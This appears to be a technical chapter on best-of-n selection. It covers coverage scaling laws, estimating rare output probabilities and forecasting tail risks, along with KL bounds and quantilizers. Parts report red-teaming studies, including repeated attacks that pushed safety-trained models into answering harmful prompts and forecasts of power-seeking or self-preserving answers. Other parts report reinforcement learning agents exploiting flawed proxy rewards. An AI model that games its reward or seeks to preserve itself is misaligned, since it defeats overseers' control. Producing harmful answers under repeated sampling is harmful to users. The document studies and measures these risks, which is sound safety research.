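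In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues measured coverage on five sets of problems, including competition mathematics (MATH), school-level word problems (GSM8K) and competitive programming (CodeContests). They drew up to 10,000 answers per problem from language models of several sizes. For SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, they made up to 250 attempts per bug. AlphaCode, an earlier system for competitive programming, was still improving at a million draws per problem.

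Small models had the largest relative gains. On CodeContests, coverage for Google's Gemma-2B rose more than 300-fold. But eight models from the Pythia family solved none of these problems in 10,000 draws each. Brown and colleagues attribute this to Pythia having seen less code in training.

Recent studies draw fewer answers from much stronger models. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 32 times on each of 290 FrontierMath problems. *Blind Spots* (2026) compares small and large models on computer terminal tasks, with 32 attempts per task, each in a fresh environment. On one of its two benchmarks, TBLITE, the small model Tmax-9B solved more tasks in 32 attempts than the much stronger GLM-5.2 did in one.

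| Generator and problems | Study | One draw | Many draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, CodeContests | Brown and colleagues | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000) |
| Pythia-160M, MATH | Brown and colleagues | 0.27% | 57% (10,000) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2, SWE-bench Lite | Brown and colleagues | 15.9% | 56% (250) |
| GPT-5, FrontierMath | Epoch AI | 29% | 46% (32) |
| Tmax-9B, terminal tasks | *Blind Spots* | 55% | 84% (32) |
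| GLM-5.2, terminal tasks | *Blind Spots* | 73% | 92% (32) |

When the scoring rule makes mistakes, selection can fall well short of coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer in the pool. On the MATH problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 draws to 98.44% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues also chose one answer from each pool, either with a reward model or by taking the most common answer, and the best improvement in accuracy over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%. Yano and colleagues have since shown that with normally distributed scores, an imperfect selector's failure rate on a problem falls at best roughly as a power of n, while a perfect selector's falls as e^(−np).

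Strong models can also have low base probabilities on hard problems. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) reports 20 attempts per model on each of a set of research-level mathematics questions. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 19 of the questions in no more than 3 of 20 attempts each. A model with a 5% chance of solving a question on each attempt has a 64% chance of solving it at least once in 20 attempts, so some questions that look impossible for a model may only be unlikely to be solved on a given attempt. When Epoch AI ran GPT-5.4 ten more times on FrontierMath's hardest tier, it solved 38% of the problems at least once, including one that no model had solved before (Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*).

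Finding one output costs, on average, the cost of a draw divided by p, so the cost of a draw limits how small a p anyone can afford to search for. Adamczewski and Bloom gave each attempt at an Erdős problem a budget of $300, and GPT-6 Astra resolved 2 of the 68 conjectures in one attempt each. Further attempts, some with larger budgets and different settings, brought the total to five. For two of the five, only one of three attempts produced a proof. The model resolved none of 56 other conjectures in 172 attempts. The attempts cost more than $220,000 in total. At $300 an attempt, a proof with a base probability of 1% would cost about $30,000 on average, and one with a base probability of 0.01% would cost about $3 million.

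### Why the average follows a power law

If each draw has probability p of solving a problem, the chance that n draws all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls exponentially with n. Coverage, the share of a benchmark's problems solved by at least one draw, usually grows much more slowly. Brown and colleagues found that it often rises by a similar amount each time the number of draws doubles.

Suppose a benchmark has 20 problems, and a single draw solves the first with probability 1/2, the second with 1/4, the third with 1/8, and so on, halving each time. The expected number of solved problems is 4.4 after 16 draws, 6.3 after 64 and 10.3 after 1,024. Each doubling of the draws adds about one solved problem until few unsolved ones remain, even though the probability of failing any given problem falls exponentially with the number of draws.

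Doubling the number of draws helps mostly with problems in a narrow range of difficulty. A problem with base probability p has a chance of about e^(−np) − e^(−2np) of getting its first correct answer between draw n and draw 2n. This chance peaks at 1/4, when p = 0.69/n. Problems with a much larger p already have a correct answer by draw n, and problems with a much smaller p still lack one at draw 2n. When Epoch AI went from one run of GPT-5 to two, coverage rose by 5.4 percentage points, but the last doubling, from 16 runs to 32, added only 1.5, so GPT-5 evidently had few problems with a base probability near 4%. Epoch AI then gave ten of the unsolved problems 100 more attempts each, and none succeeded. The chance of 1,000 straight failures would be 0.004% if all ten problems had a base probability of 1%, and 90% if they had a base probability of 0.01%.

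Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, work out the general case. Let g(p) be the density of base probabilities across the benchmark, so that a large g(p) means many problems have a base probability near p. The average failure rate after n draws is

∫ (1 − p)ⁿ g(p) dp, with p running from 0 to 1.

If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the integral is exactly 1/(n + 1). More generally, suppose g(p) is close to C·p^(b−1) for small p, where C and b are positive constants. For large n only small p matters, so (1 − p)ⁿ can be replaced by e^(−np). Substituting t = np gives

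C·n^(−b) ∫ e^(−t) t^(b−1) dt = C·Γ(b)·n^(−b),

where Γ is the gamma function, the standard name for the integral that remains. The average failure rate therefore falls as a power of n. After n draws, the unsolved problems are mostly those with p below about 1/n, and the fraction of problems that hard shrinks as n^(−b). With b = 1/2, halving the failure rate takes four times as many draws.

Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse under mild conditions, so a power law in the average implies this pile-up of very hard problems near p = 0. They tested the account on Brown and colleagues' data for the Pythia models on 128 MATH problems, and on data from repeated attempts to make AI models answer 159 harmful prompts. The failure rate fell exponentially on each problem and each prompt, while most of the averages followed power laws. Llama 3 8B was the exception, with an average failure rate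 on the harmful prompts that fell faster than any power law. The theory predicts this, because the attack succeeded on every prompt within the number of attempts allowed, so no prompts had p near 0.

### Extrapolating from a few draws

Since 10,000 draws per problem take a lot of compute, researchers would like to predict coverage from far fewer. The simplest method is to fit a straight line to the coverage curve on logarithmic axes. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can give badly wrong predictions, including success rates above 100%. This is partly because the points on the curve all come from the same draws, so they are not independent. Also, a power law may appear only at values of n beyond the range of the data.

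Their own method assumes that the base probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible two-parameter family between 0 and 1. They fit it directly to the number of correct answers for each problem, and take more draws on the problems with the fewest successes. Across three benchmarks, the method's forecasts were closer than those of earlier methods to the results of 10,000 actual draws per problem.

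But the forecast depends on the assumed family. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that n draws per problem determine only the first n moments of g, which are the averages of p, p², …, pⁿ. More problems make the estimates of those averages more precise but give no information about higher moments. They construct two benchmarks that give identical results at 64 draws per problem, however many problems each contains. Beyond 64 draws, the failure rate falls as 1/(n + 1) in one benchmark and eventually falls exponentially in the other.

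They then measured how much this matters, treating the 10,000-draw results of Brown and colleagues as the truth. For Llama-3-70B on MATH, the failure rate after 1,000 draws was 3.1%. Results from 16 draws per problem are compatible with a failure rate anywhere from 0.003% to 7.6%, while results from 64 draws narrow the range to between 3.1% and 3.2%.

One school-level problem caused a different kind of error. On GSM8K, Llama-3-70B solved each of 126 problems in more than a fifth of its draws, but it solved the remaining one in only 13 of 10,000. A set of 1,000 draws fails to solve that problem 27% of the time, which accounts for practically all of the 0.21% average failure rate across the 127 problems. A beta distribution fitted to 64 draws per problem predicted a failure rate of 0.001%, because a smooth curve cannot represent a single isolated hard problem.

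On CodeContests, 87 of the 140 problems had no correct answer in 10,000 draws. If each draw had a one in 100,000 chance of being correct, 10,000 draws would include no correct answer 90% of the time, so the data can't separate problems that need ten times as many draws from problems that the model will never solve.

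## Estimating the rare probability and counting the draws

Ten thousand failed draws on a CodeContests problem give an upper bound on p, though they can't show that it is zero. A class with base probability p has a 95% chance of turning up within 3/p draws. So if m draws all miss it, p is below 3/m with 95% confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three. For each of the 87 unsolved problems, the bound is 3 in 10,000.

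The limit is often too weak to help with selection. If a tester reads 1,000 of a generator's answers and finds no bad one, the base probability of a bad answer could still be 0.3%. At that rate, 17% of pools of 64 answers would contain a bad one. To bring that share below 1%, the tester would have to read about 19,000 answers without finding a bad one.

Measuring p takes even more draws than bounding it. The relative error of a count is about one divided by the square root of the number of cases, so an error of 10% requires 100 cases, or about 100/p draws. For a probability of one in a billion, that is about 10¹¹ draws, as Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*.

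Bad outputs are often too improbable for an ordinary test to find. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 random draws per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

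### Reading the probability from the model

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, so one pass through the model gives the probability of a fixed text, even when that probability is tiny. A class usually contains too many texts to add up their probabilities this way, but some classes have a shortcut.

Yang and colleagues use it for outputs that contain a particular word. They draw an output in the ordinary way and, at each step until the word appears, record the model's probability of producing that word next. They then add up these probabilities. If an output has 50 tokens and the word has a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁸ at every step, the sum is 10⁻⁶. The expected sum is exactly p, because the probability recorded at each step averages to the chance that the word first appears there, and the word can first appear at only one step.

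Every draw therefore contributes to the estimate, even if the word never appears, and the same draw can be used for every word in the vocabulary. For the rarest words that Yang and colleagues tested on GPT-2 Small, with probabilities near one in a billion, the estimated error was 0.74%.

The shortcut works only for a class that a single next token can complete. It doesn't work for answers that are fluent but wrong, because no single token makes an answer wrong. The probabilities must also be the ones the generator samples from. Lowering the sampling temperature changes them, and discarding unlikely tokens sets many of them to zero.

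### Importance sampling from a worse model

For other classes, the rare outputs can come from a second model, called the proposal, that produces the class much more often than the generator does. Each draw from the proposal that falls in the class is weighted by its probability under the generator divided by its probability under the proposal. Draws outside the class count as zero, and the average over all draws estimates p. If half of the proposal's outputs are in the class, and each of those is 500 million times less likely under the generator, the estimate is ½ × 1/500,000,000, or 10⁻⁹. By the e^KL rule, the method needs few draws if the proposal is close to the generator's distribution within the class.

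The estimate is correct on average for any proposal that can produce every output in the class, but a single run can be badly wrong. Suppose the generator insults the user in English with probability 10⁻⁹ and in French with probability 9 × 10⁻⁹, and the proposal almost always does it in English. A thousand draws then give a steady estimate of 10⁻⁹, a tenth of the true value. The average is correct only because the proposal very rarely produces a French insult, which gets an enormous weight. Until one appears, you can't tell from the weights that the estimate is too low.

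Angell and colleagues build a proposal distribution by steering the model being tested. They subtract its average activations on safe examples from those on unsafe examples and add the difference to its activations while it generates text. To keep the proposal close to the original model, they can mix the two models' probabilities or switch to the original model after the first few tokens. The estimates matched counts from 10,000 ordinary draws while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities of about 10⁻⁴. Some estimates are as low as 5 × 10⁻¹², which is far too low to check with 10,000 draws.

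They also found that p can depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. They had another model rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each without changing the meaning. For one request, the chance that Phi-4 would answer harmfully rose from about one in a million to 19% under the worst rewording. So an estimate of p for one prompt is a poor guide to p for the same request in other words.

Yang and colleagues tested much rarer events, using the word probabilities described above as a reference. Their proposal distribution is a copy of the model trained to produce the target word more often, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original. For 50-token outputs and probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, about 1,100 draws put 95% of estimates within a factor of ten of the truth, while plain counting needed 92 million. Even with training included, the method took about 950 times less computation.

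The advantage shrinks for harder events. When an output had to contain three given words in any order, the largest saving in compute, including training, was 11-fold, and plain counting took less compute for the more common combinations. The models were also small, with at most 2.6 billion parameters. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) instead uses a random walk through whole texts that favours high scores. When Yang and colleagues tried this on their word events, it found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000.

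### Estimates that need no proposal

Splitting methods break one rare event into a chain of more common ones, so they don't need a proposal distribution. For example, an event with probability 10⁻⁹ might consist of nine steps, each with probability 1/10 given that the previous step has happened. A few hundred samples are enough to estimate the probability of each step.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, apply a related idea to half-written answers. Suppose 100 answers are under way, each with a weight of 0.01, and two look likely to end badly. The method copies those two until there are 50, each with a weight of 0.0004, and thins the other 98 to 50, each with a weight of 0.0196. All of them then continue with ordinary draws from the generator. At the end, the weights of the bad answers add up to an estimate of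 p. A poor guess about which answers will end badly makes the estimate noisier, but it is still right on average.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies a related problem, in which the input is random and the model always outputs its most likely next token. The probability is therefore over prompts, not over repeated draws for one prompt. Wu and Hilton chose target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, which they measured with 4.3 billion runs of very small models, and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

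Two of the paper's methods use importance sampling to search for inputs that produce the target token. A third, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, splits the model's last internal state into two parts and treats them as independent. It combines every first part with every second part, so 65,536 runs yield 4.3 billion artificial states, and it doesn't have to find an input that produces the token. Importance sampling did best, Quadratic Logit Decomposition came next, and fitting a normal curve was barely better than giving every token the same estimate.

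The error measure in this comparison is infinite for an estimate of zero, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the test without the adjustment. For the rarest tokens, the importance-sampling estimates often collapsed to zero, while Quadratic Logit Decomposition gave estimates that were too high. Parulekar and Liu's own splitting method, which works on internal states, had less bias but larger errors on some tokens. The ranking of the methods depended on how heavily the measure penalized underestimates. Someone who wants to know whether selection can reach a bad output would usually prefer an overestimate to an underestimate.

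### Forecasting the worst of many queries

A developer can measure p for a few hundred or a few thousand queries, but users will send many more, some with a higher p than any query in the test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast how much higher. They define a query's *elicitation probability* as the chance that one answer to it shows a given behaviour, which is the base probability p with that query as the prompt.

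They convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. For each of the ten highest scores in the test set, they plot the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score at least as high. If the highest scores follow a Gumbel distribution, the extreme-value type that normal and exponential scores share, these points lie close to a straight line. They fit a line and extend it to the fraction 1/n to forecast the highest p among n queries.

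On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p by the same factor. Suppose that among 1,000 test queries the tenth-highest p is 10⁻⁶ and the highest is 10⁻⁴. Then −log₁₀ p falls from 6 for the worst query in 100 to 4 for the worst in 1,000, a factor of 2/3. Applying the same factor again gives a forecast of 10^(−2.67) for the worst in 10,000 and 10^(−1.78), or about 1 in 60, for the worst in 100,000. None of the 1,000 test queries would be likely to show the behaviour in a single answer.

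Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 kinds of dangerous request, using 100,000 model-written queries for each. They used 100 to 1,000 of the queries to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. When forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten.

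They compared this with fitting a normal distribution to all the scores, which had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. The normal fit underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method. The gap was wider for forecasts of the fraction of queries that would exceed a given p, where the normal fit was wrong by a factor of several thousand and the Gumbel method by a factor of six or seven. The normal curve is fitted mostly to ordinary queries, and a small error in a tail score becomes a large error in its estimated frequency, as with the inverted √(2 ln n) bound.

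They also forecast *aggregate risk*, the chance that at least one of n queries produces the behaviour when each is answered once. From 1,000 test queries, they forecast this for up to 500,000 queries, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude. Aggregate risk could be high even when no single query had a high p. In another experiment, they varied the instructions that gave a model a particular job and forecast the highest probability that it would choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. The average error was 0.05 in the probability itself, compared with 0.12 for the normal fit.

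The forecasts have several limits:

- Ten points determine the line, so a different sample of test queries can give quite a different forecast, and a small test set may not reach the part of the tail where the line is straight.
- In most of the misuse tests, p was the probability of one fixed sentence, because a single pass through the model gives it. A smaller test counted answers containing a keyword, with 100 to 500 draws per query. Its average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but with so few draws it mostly covered values of p above 1%.
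- The method assumes that users' queries resemble the test queries. Someone trying to break a model will change their queries in response to what works.
- The longest forecasts covered about three orders of magnitude. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion would take six.

Angell and colleagues replaced the fixed sentences with their importance-sampling estimates. Using 30% of 7,725 reworded requests, they predicted the highest p in the remaining 70% well, but this extrapolated by little more than a factor of two.

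### When n draws count as fewer

The formulas for n assume independent draws, which near-duplicate answers don't necessarily violate. If a generator gives the same answer half the time, two copies in a pool can still be independent draws, and the chance of finding a class with base probability p is still 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. But repetition limits how far selection can favour the repeated answer, since an answer with base probability 1/2 can become at most twice as likely, however large the pool.

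Draws are dependent when they share something random, such as an opening paragraph. Suppose a system writes 8 openings and continues each one 8 times. If the opening alone determines whether an answer falls in a class with p = 1%, a pool of 64 answers contains the class only 7.7% of the time, the same as 8 independent draws. The pool still averages 0.64 such answers, but they come in groups of eight. If only the continuation matters, the pool behaves like 64 independent draws and contains the class 47% of the time.

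A tester can measure the effective number of draws for a particular class. If a class with p = 1% appears in 20% of pools of 64, the effective number is the n that solves 1 − 0.99ⁿ = 0.2, which is about 22.

If scores are standard normal and every two draws in a pool have a correlation of r, each score is the sum of a part that the whole pool shares and a part of its own, which has a standard deviation of √(1 − r). Selection can only choose among the separate parts, so the expected maximum is √(1 − r) times its value for independent draws. With r = 0.5, the best of 64 averages 1.66 standard deviations above the mean instead of 2.34, about the same as the best of 13 independent draws. The best of a million such draws averages about the same as the best of 2,000 independent draws.

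Like the standard deviation, the correlation has to be measured among answers to one prompt, over repeated pools.

### Counting draws across a whole service

A service that answers N queries with best-of-n selection makes N·n draws in total. Liu and colleagues cite more than 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. If a service of that size took the best of 64 for every message, it would make 160 billion draws a day. A class with p = 10⁻⁹ would appear in about one pool in 16 million, or about 160 pools a day.

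All 160 of these outputs reach a user if the proxy score ranks the class above everything else, and practically none do if it ranks the class last. Without selection, 2.5 a day would reach a user. A tester who looks at single pools would almost certainly see none of these outputs. The odd 20-token string with probability 10⁻⁴⁰ is too unlikely to expect even at this scale.

The total is this simple only if p is about the same for every query. If every query has a p of one in a million, the best of 64 raises the share of pools with a bad answer to 64 in a million. The average p is also one in a million if one query in a million always gets a bad answer and the rest never do, but then the share stays at one in a million, because the extra draws only add bad answers to pools that already had one. Real services fall between these cases, so the distribution of p across queries matters as well as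 its average.

### When the winners retrain the generator

All of these counts assume one-shot selection. If a developer trains the generator on the winners and then selects again, the rounds multiply. After one round of best-of-n, a winner has a quantile of at most u with probability uⁿ. If the retrained generator reproduces the winners' distribution perfectly, a single draw from it has that same probability, and n draws all stay at or below u with probability

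(uⁿ)ⁿ = u^(n²).

Two rounds of best-of-n selection give the distribution of the best of n² draws from the original generator. After k rounds, it is the best of n^k draws, as Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) note in *BOND*. Similarly, if ten groups of ten each send their winner to a final, the winner of the final is the best of 100.

The table shows the effect of repeated rounds of best-of-10 on a generator with normal scores. The last column is the chance that the winner is among the original generator's top one in a million.

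| Rounds | Equivalent one-shot n | Expected score | Top one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.54 | 0.001% |
| 2 | 100 | 2.51 | 0.01% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.1% |
| 4 | 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.0% |
| 5 | 100,000 | 4.38 | 9.5% |
| 6 | 1 million | 4.86 | 63% |

Six rounds with ten draws per prompt therefore match one round with a million draws per prompt, and can reach a flaw in the proxy that no pool of practical size would. Real training doesn't reproduce the winners perfectly, so the equivalent number of draws can be lower or higher than n^k. If the first round produces 10,000 winners, they will probably include no output from the top one in a million, and the retrained model may not learn to produce any. But a model also generalizes from its training examples, and it might pick up a pattern that the score rewards and carry it further than any winner did.

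Sessa and colleagues use the n^k relation in BOND, a training method that teaches a model to imitate its own best-of-n winners. They repeat the method with n = 2 instead of choosing one large n, partly because best-of-n sampling takes a lot of compute when n is large, and because a large n makes errors in the estimated quantiles matter more. Ten perfect rounds would be equivalent to the best of 1,024. *Faster WIND* (2024), a later paper on the same kind of training, notes that the reference model can also be updated by a running average. There are then no distinct rounds to count, so the equivalent n is only a rough guess.

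### Selection block by block

A system can also exceed its nominal n without retraining by selecting among blocks of text as it writes the answer. It draws n versions of the first block, keeps the best, draws n continuations of that, and so on.

Suppose an answer has ten blocks and its score is the sum of ten independent, equally variable normal parts, so each part has a standard deviation 1/√10 that of the whole score. Picking the best of 4 candidates for each block raises that block's score by 1.03 of its own standard deviations on average, so ten blocks gain 10 × 1.03/√10 = 3.26 standard deviations of the whole score. Matching that by selecting among whole answers would take about 1,000 draws, while the blockwise system writes only as much text as four answers. The KL divergence from the generator is similar, at 6.4 nats for the blocks and 5.9 for the best of 1,000.

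The ten sets of four blocks can form 4¹⁰ answers, or about a million, and under these assumptions the system returns the best one. But because the answers are built from the same 40 blocks, they are equivalent to only about 1,000 independent draws. In practice the gain is usually smaller, because a half-written answer is harder to score and a good opening doesn't always lead to a good ending.

Selecting block by block also raises the limit on how much likelier a rare output can become. Each block can become up to four times likelier than under the generator, so a ten-block answer can become up to 4¹⁰ times likelier, compared with at most four times when selecting among four whole answers.

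## Bounding how much selection can raise the chance of a bad output

The factor of four for whole answers follows from a general limit: best-of-n selection can make any output at most n times likelier. Beirami and colleagues' exact probability for a selected output, Fⁿ − Gⁿ, shows why. F − G is the output's base probability p, and a difference of two n-th powers factors as

Fⁿ − Gⁿ = (F − G)(Fⁿ⁻¹ + Fⁿ⁻²G + … + Gⁿ⁻¹).

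The second bracket has n terms, each at most 1, so the probability after selection is at most np. The ratio of this probability to p is close to n only when F and G are both close to 1, so the output must outscore nearly everything else and be much rarer than 1/n. When p is above 1/n, the ratio is at most 1/p, which is less than n, because no probability can exceed 1.

The same limit applies to the cost of bad outputs. Give every output a cost of zero or more. The winner is one of the n outputs in the pool, so its cost is at most the total cost of the pool, and that total averages n times the cost of a single draw:

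E[cost after selection] ≤ n · E[cost of one draw].

This proof doesn't assume anything about the proxy score, and the draws don't have to be independent. It holds even if an adversary designed the score to pick the worst output every time.

Suppose an airline's chatbot wrongly promises a $100 refund in one answer out of 10,000, for an average cost of one cent per answer. Selecting the best of 64 answers can raise that average to at most 64 cents. If the proxy ranks the false promises above all other answers, the average rises to 63.8 cents.

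When true values can be positive as well as negative, the limit applies to the shortfall from the highest possible value, if there is one. If no answer is worth more than 1 and the generator's answers average 0.95, the average shortfall is 0.05. Best-of-10 selection can raise that at most tenfold, to 0.5, so the selected answers average at least 0.5.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026), which compares selection with training and with prompt revision, includes a small example with exact numbers. The generator has five outputs, and the proxy gives its highest score to the rarest one, which is nearly worthless.

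| Output | True value | Proxy score | Generator | Best of 8 | Best of 64 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| b | 0.5 | 0.45 | 30% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| c | 0.9 | 0.80 | 16% | 55% | 7% | 0% |
| d | 0.4 | 0.92 | 3.5% | 24% | 65% | 0.7% |
| e | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.5% | 3.9% | 27% | 99.3% |

At n = 64, output e is 55 times more likely than under the generator, close to the limit of 64. Output d is 19 times more likely at n = 64, but at n = 1,000 it is less likely than under the generator, because nearly every pool then contains e.

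### The KL divergence of best-of-n

When outputs don't tie, the logarithm of the density ratio at quantile u is ln n + (n − 1) ln u, and the KL divergence is its average over the winners. For a single draw, −ln u has an exponential distribution with mean 1. The winner has the smallest of n such values, which averages 1/n, like the first of n light bulbs to fail. The KL divergence is therefore

ln n − (n − 1)/n.

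The KL divergence of best-of-n from the generator is 0.64 nats for n = 4, 3.17 for n = 64 and 5.91 for n = 1,000. OpenAI notes that because it grows so slowly, best-of-n is suitable only for small amounts of optimization. OpenAI's reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before true value began to fall, and best-of-n needs about 60,000 draws to reach 10 nats.

OpenAI gave the formula as exact for distributions in which no single output has positive probability. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound in general, though many papers had used it for language models as if it were always exact.

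An output with positive probability covers a range of quantiles, from G to F. Its density ratio is the average of n·uⁿ⁻¹ over that range, whereas the formula uses the value of n·uⁿ⁻¹ at each quantile u. Because x ln x is convex, its value at an average is at most the average of its values. Each output therefore adds no more to the true divergence than its range adds to the formula, and summing over all outputs gives the bound.

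The gap can be large. With Beirami and colleagues' two equally likely outputs, the divergence is

ln 2 − h(1/2ⁿ), where h(x) = −x ln x − (1 − x) ln(1 − x).

For a generator with two equally likely outputs, the KL divergence of the best-of-n distribution from the generator's own never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, because further draws change almost nothing once selection nearly always returns the better output. The formula log n − (n − 1)/n grows without limit and already gives 3.17 nats at n = 64.

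The formula's error is usually negligible for long texts. Beirami and colleagues prove that it is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the generator's most likely output. With δ = 10⁻⁶ and n = 64, the bound is 0.008 nats. But when they asked a language model for the capital of France, the formula's value was clearly too high even at n = 20, because the model kept giving the same few answers.

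The divergence can seem to level off and then grow again at larger n. In another of their examples, the highest-scoring output has probability 0.0001 and four others share the rest equally. The divergence is 1.37 nats at n = 20 and only 1.41 at n = 100. But as n approaches 10,000, pools start to contain the rare output, and the divergence climbs towards ln 10,000, or 9.2 nats.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer as a milder alternative to a system that always takes the highest-scoring action. A quantilizer ranks the outputs of a base distribution by proxy score and picks at random from the top fraction q. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2015) suggests using a base distribution of actions people would be likely to take. A plan that lowers the cancer rate by spreading another fatal illness might score highly, but people would almost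 never choose it, so a quantilizer would rarely choose it either.

A quantilizer keeps only the top fraction q of the base distribution, in its original proportions, so the probability of an output it keeps rises from p to p/q. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves that no output's probability rises by more than a factor of 1/q, even if the output straddles the threshold. By the argument above, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has an expected cost of at most 100 times the generator's.

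Taylor also proved that no other rule gets a higher average proxy score under the same limit on worst-case cost. If a rule makes an output t times likelier and all the cost comes from that output, the rule's expected cost is t times the generator's. The worst case therefore depends only on the largest density ratio. To get the highest average proxy score with no ratio above 1/q, a rule should multiply the probability of the highest-scoring output by 1/q, then do the same for the next, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. That happens after the top fraction q of the generator's probability, so the rule is a quantilizer.

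Best-of-n selection and a quantilizer with q = 1/n have the same limit of n on the density ratio. For n = 64 and normal scores they compare as follows:

| | Best of 64 | Quantilizer, q = 1/64 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest possible density ratio | 64 | 64 |
| Mean quantile | 0.985 | 0.992 |
| Mean score, in standard deviations | 2.34 | 2.51 |
| KL divergence, in nats | 3.17 | 4.16 |
| Chance of returning a top-ranked class with p = 0.1% | 6.2% | 6.4% |
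| Chance of returning a top-ranked class with p = 1/64 | 63% | 100% |

The best of 64 falls outside the generator's top 1/64 in 37% of pools, so it has a lower mean score than a quantilizer that samples only from that top 1/64, and a lower chance of returning a top-ranked failure. When the two methods have equal KL divergence from the generator, best-of-64 has the higher mean score. A quantilizer with the same divergence as best-of-64, 3.17 nats, has q = 0.042 and a mean score of 2.14, compared with 2.34 for best-of-64. Beirami and colleagues found the same advantage for best-of-n over redrawing until a score passes a threshold, which produces the same distribution as a quantilizer.

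Redrawing requires knowing the threshold. Without it, a selector can draw 640 outputs and pick at random among the best 10. The chance that this pick is bad is at most a tenth of the expected number of bad outputs among all 640, so selection can again raise the chance of a bad output by a factor of at most 640/10 = 64. The pick's mean quantile is 0.991, close to the exact quantilizer's.

Carey tested approximate quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed proxies, such as rewarding a hopping robot for leaning forward. The quantilizers learned to imitate the highest-scoring human demonstrations. They beat reinforcement learning agents on true value in all three tasks, because the agents exploited the proxy. A quantilizer substantially outperformed imitation of all the demonstrations only on the hopping robot, with q = 0.01, and the quantilizers did somewhat worse than it on the other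 two tasks.

### Selection as a short message

Choosing one of 64 drafts takes six bits of information, enough to record the winning draft's number. A 2021 post listed on *Quantilization*, an index page on the LessWrong forum, argues more generally that a quantilizer with q = 2⁻ᵇ does about as well on any goal as a perfect optimizer whose output is limited to b bits.

The argument assumes a base distribution that favours short strings, as when random bits spell out the instructions. The best plan of b bits then has a base probability of at least 2⁻ᵇ, up to a constant factor. A quantilizer whose q is no larger than that probability picks only outputs that score at least as high as the plan. Conversely, a pseudo-random generator can produce a numbered list of plans. If the list has a few times 2ᵇ entries, at least one almost certainly belongs to the top fraction 2⁻ᵇ. An optimizer with slightly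 more than b bits can output that entry's number with an instruction to carry out the plan.

The post calls quantilizers a failure because MIRI's researchers had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its output and were not satisfied with the idea. A short message can have large effects if it names a powerful program. But the post's conclusion depends heavily on the base distribution. A quantilizer over human actions or a language model's answers picks such a program at most 1/q times as often as the generator produces it. Six bits are enough to choose a harmful program from 64 drafts, but only if one of the drafts contains it.

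### The argument about extremal Goodhart

If the region where the proxy stops tracking the goal has probability p under the generator, a single round of best-of-n selection returns an output from it with probability at most np, no matter how high the scores there are. Selection is therefore unlikely to return an output from a region much rarer than 1/n. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* (Kosoy, 2018) presents quantilization as a way to deal with extremal Goodhart for a similar reason.

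A best-of-64 system only returns answers that a user could have received by asking the same question 64 times, a limit that does not apply to a system that searches all possible texts for the highest score.

The table gives the chance that selection returns a class of failures when the proxy ranks the class above everything else.

| Base probability | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
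| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| One in a million | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

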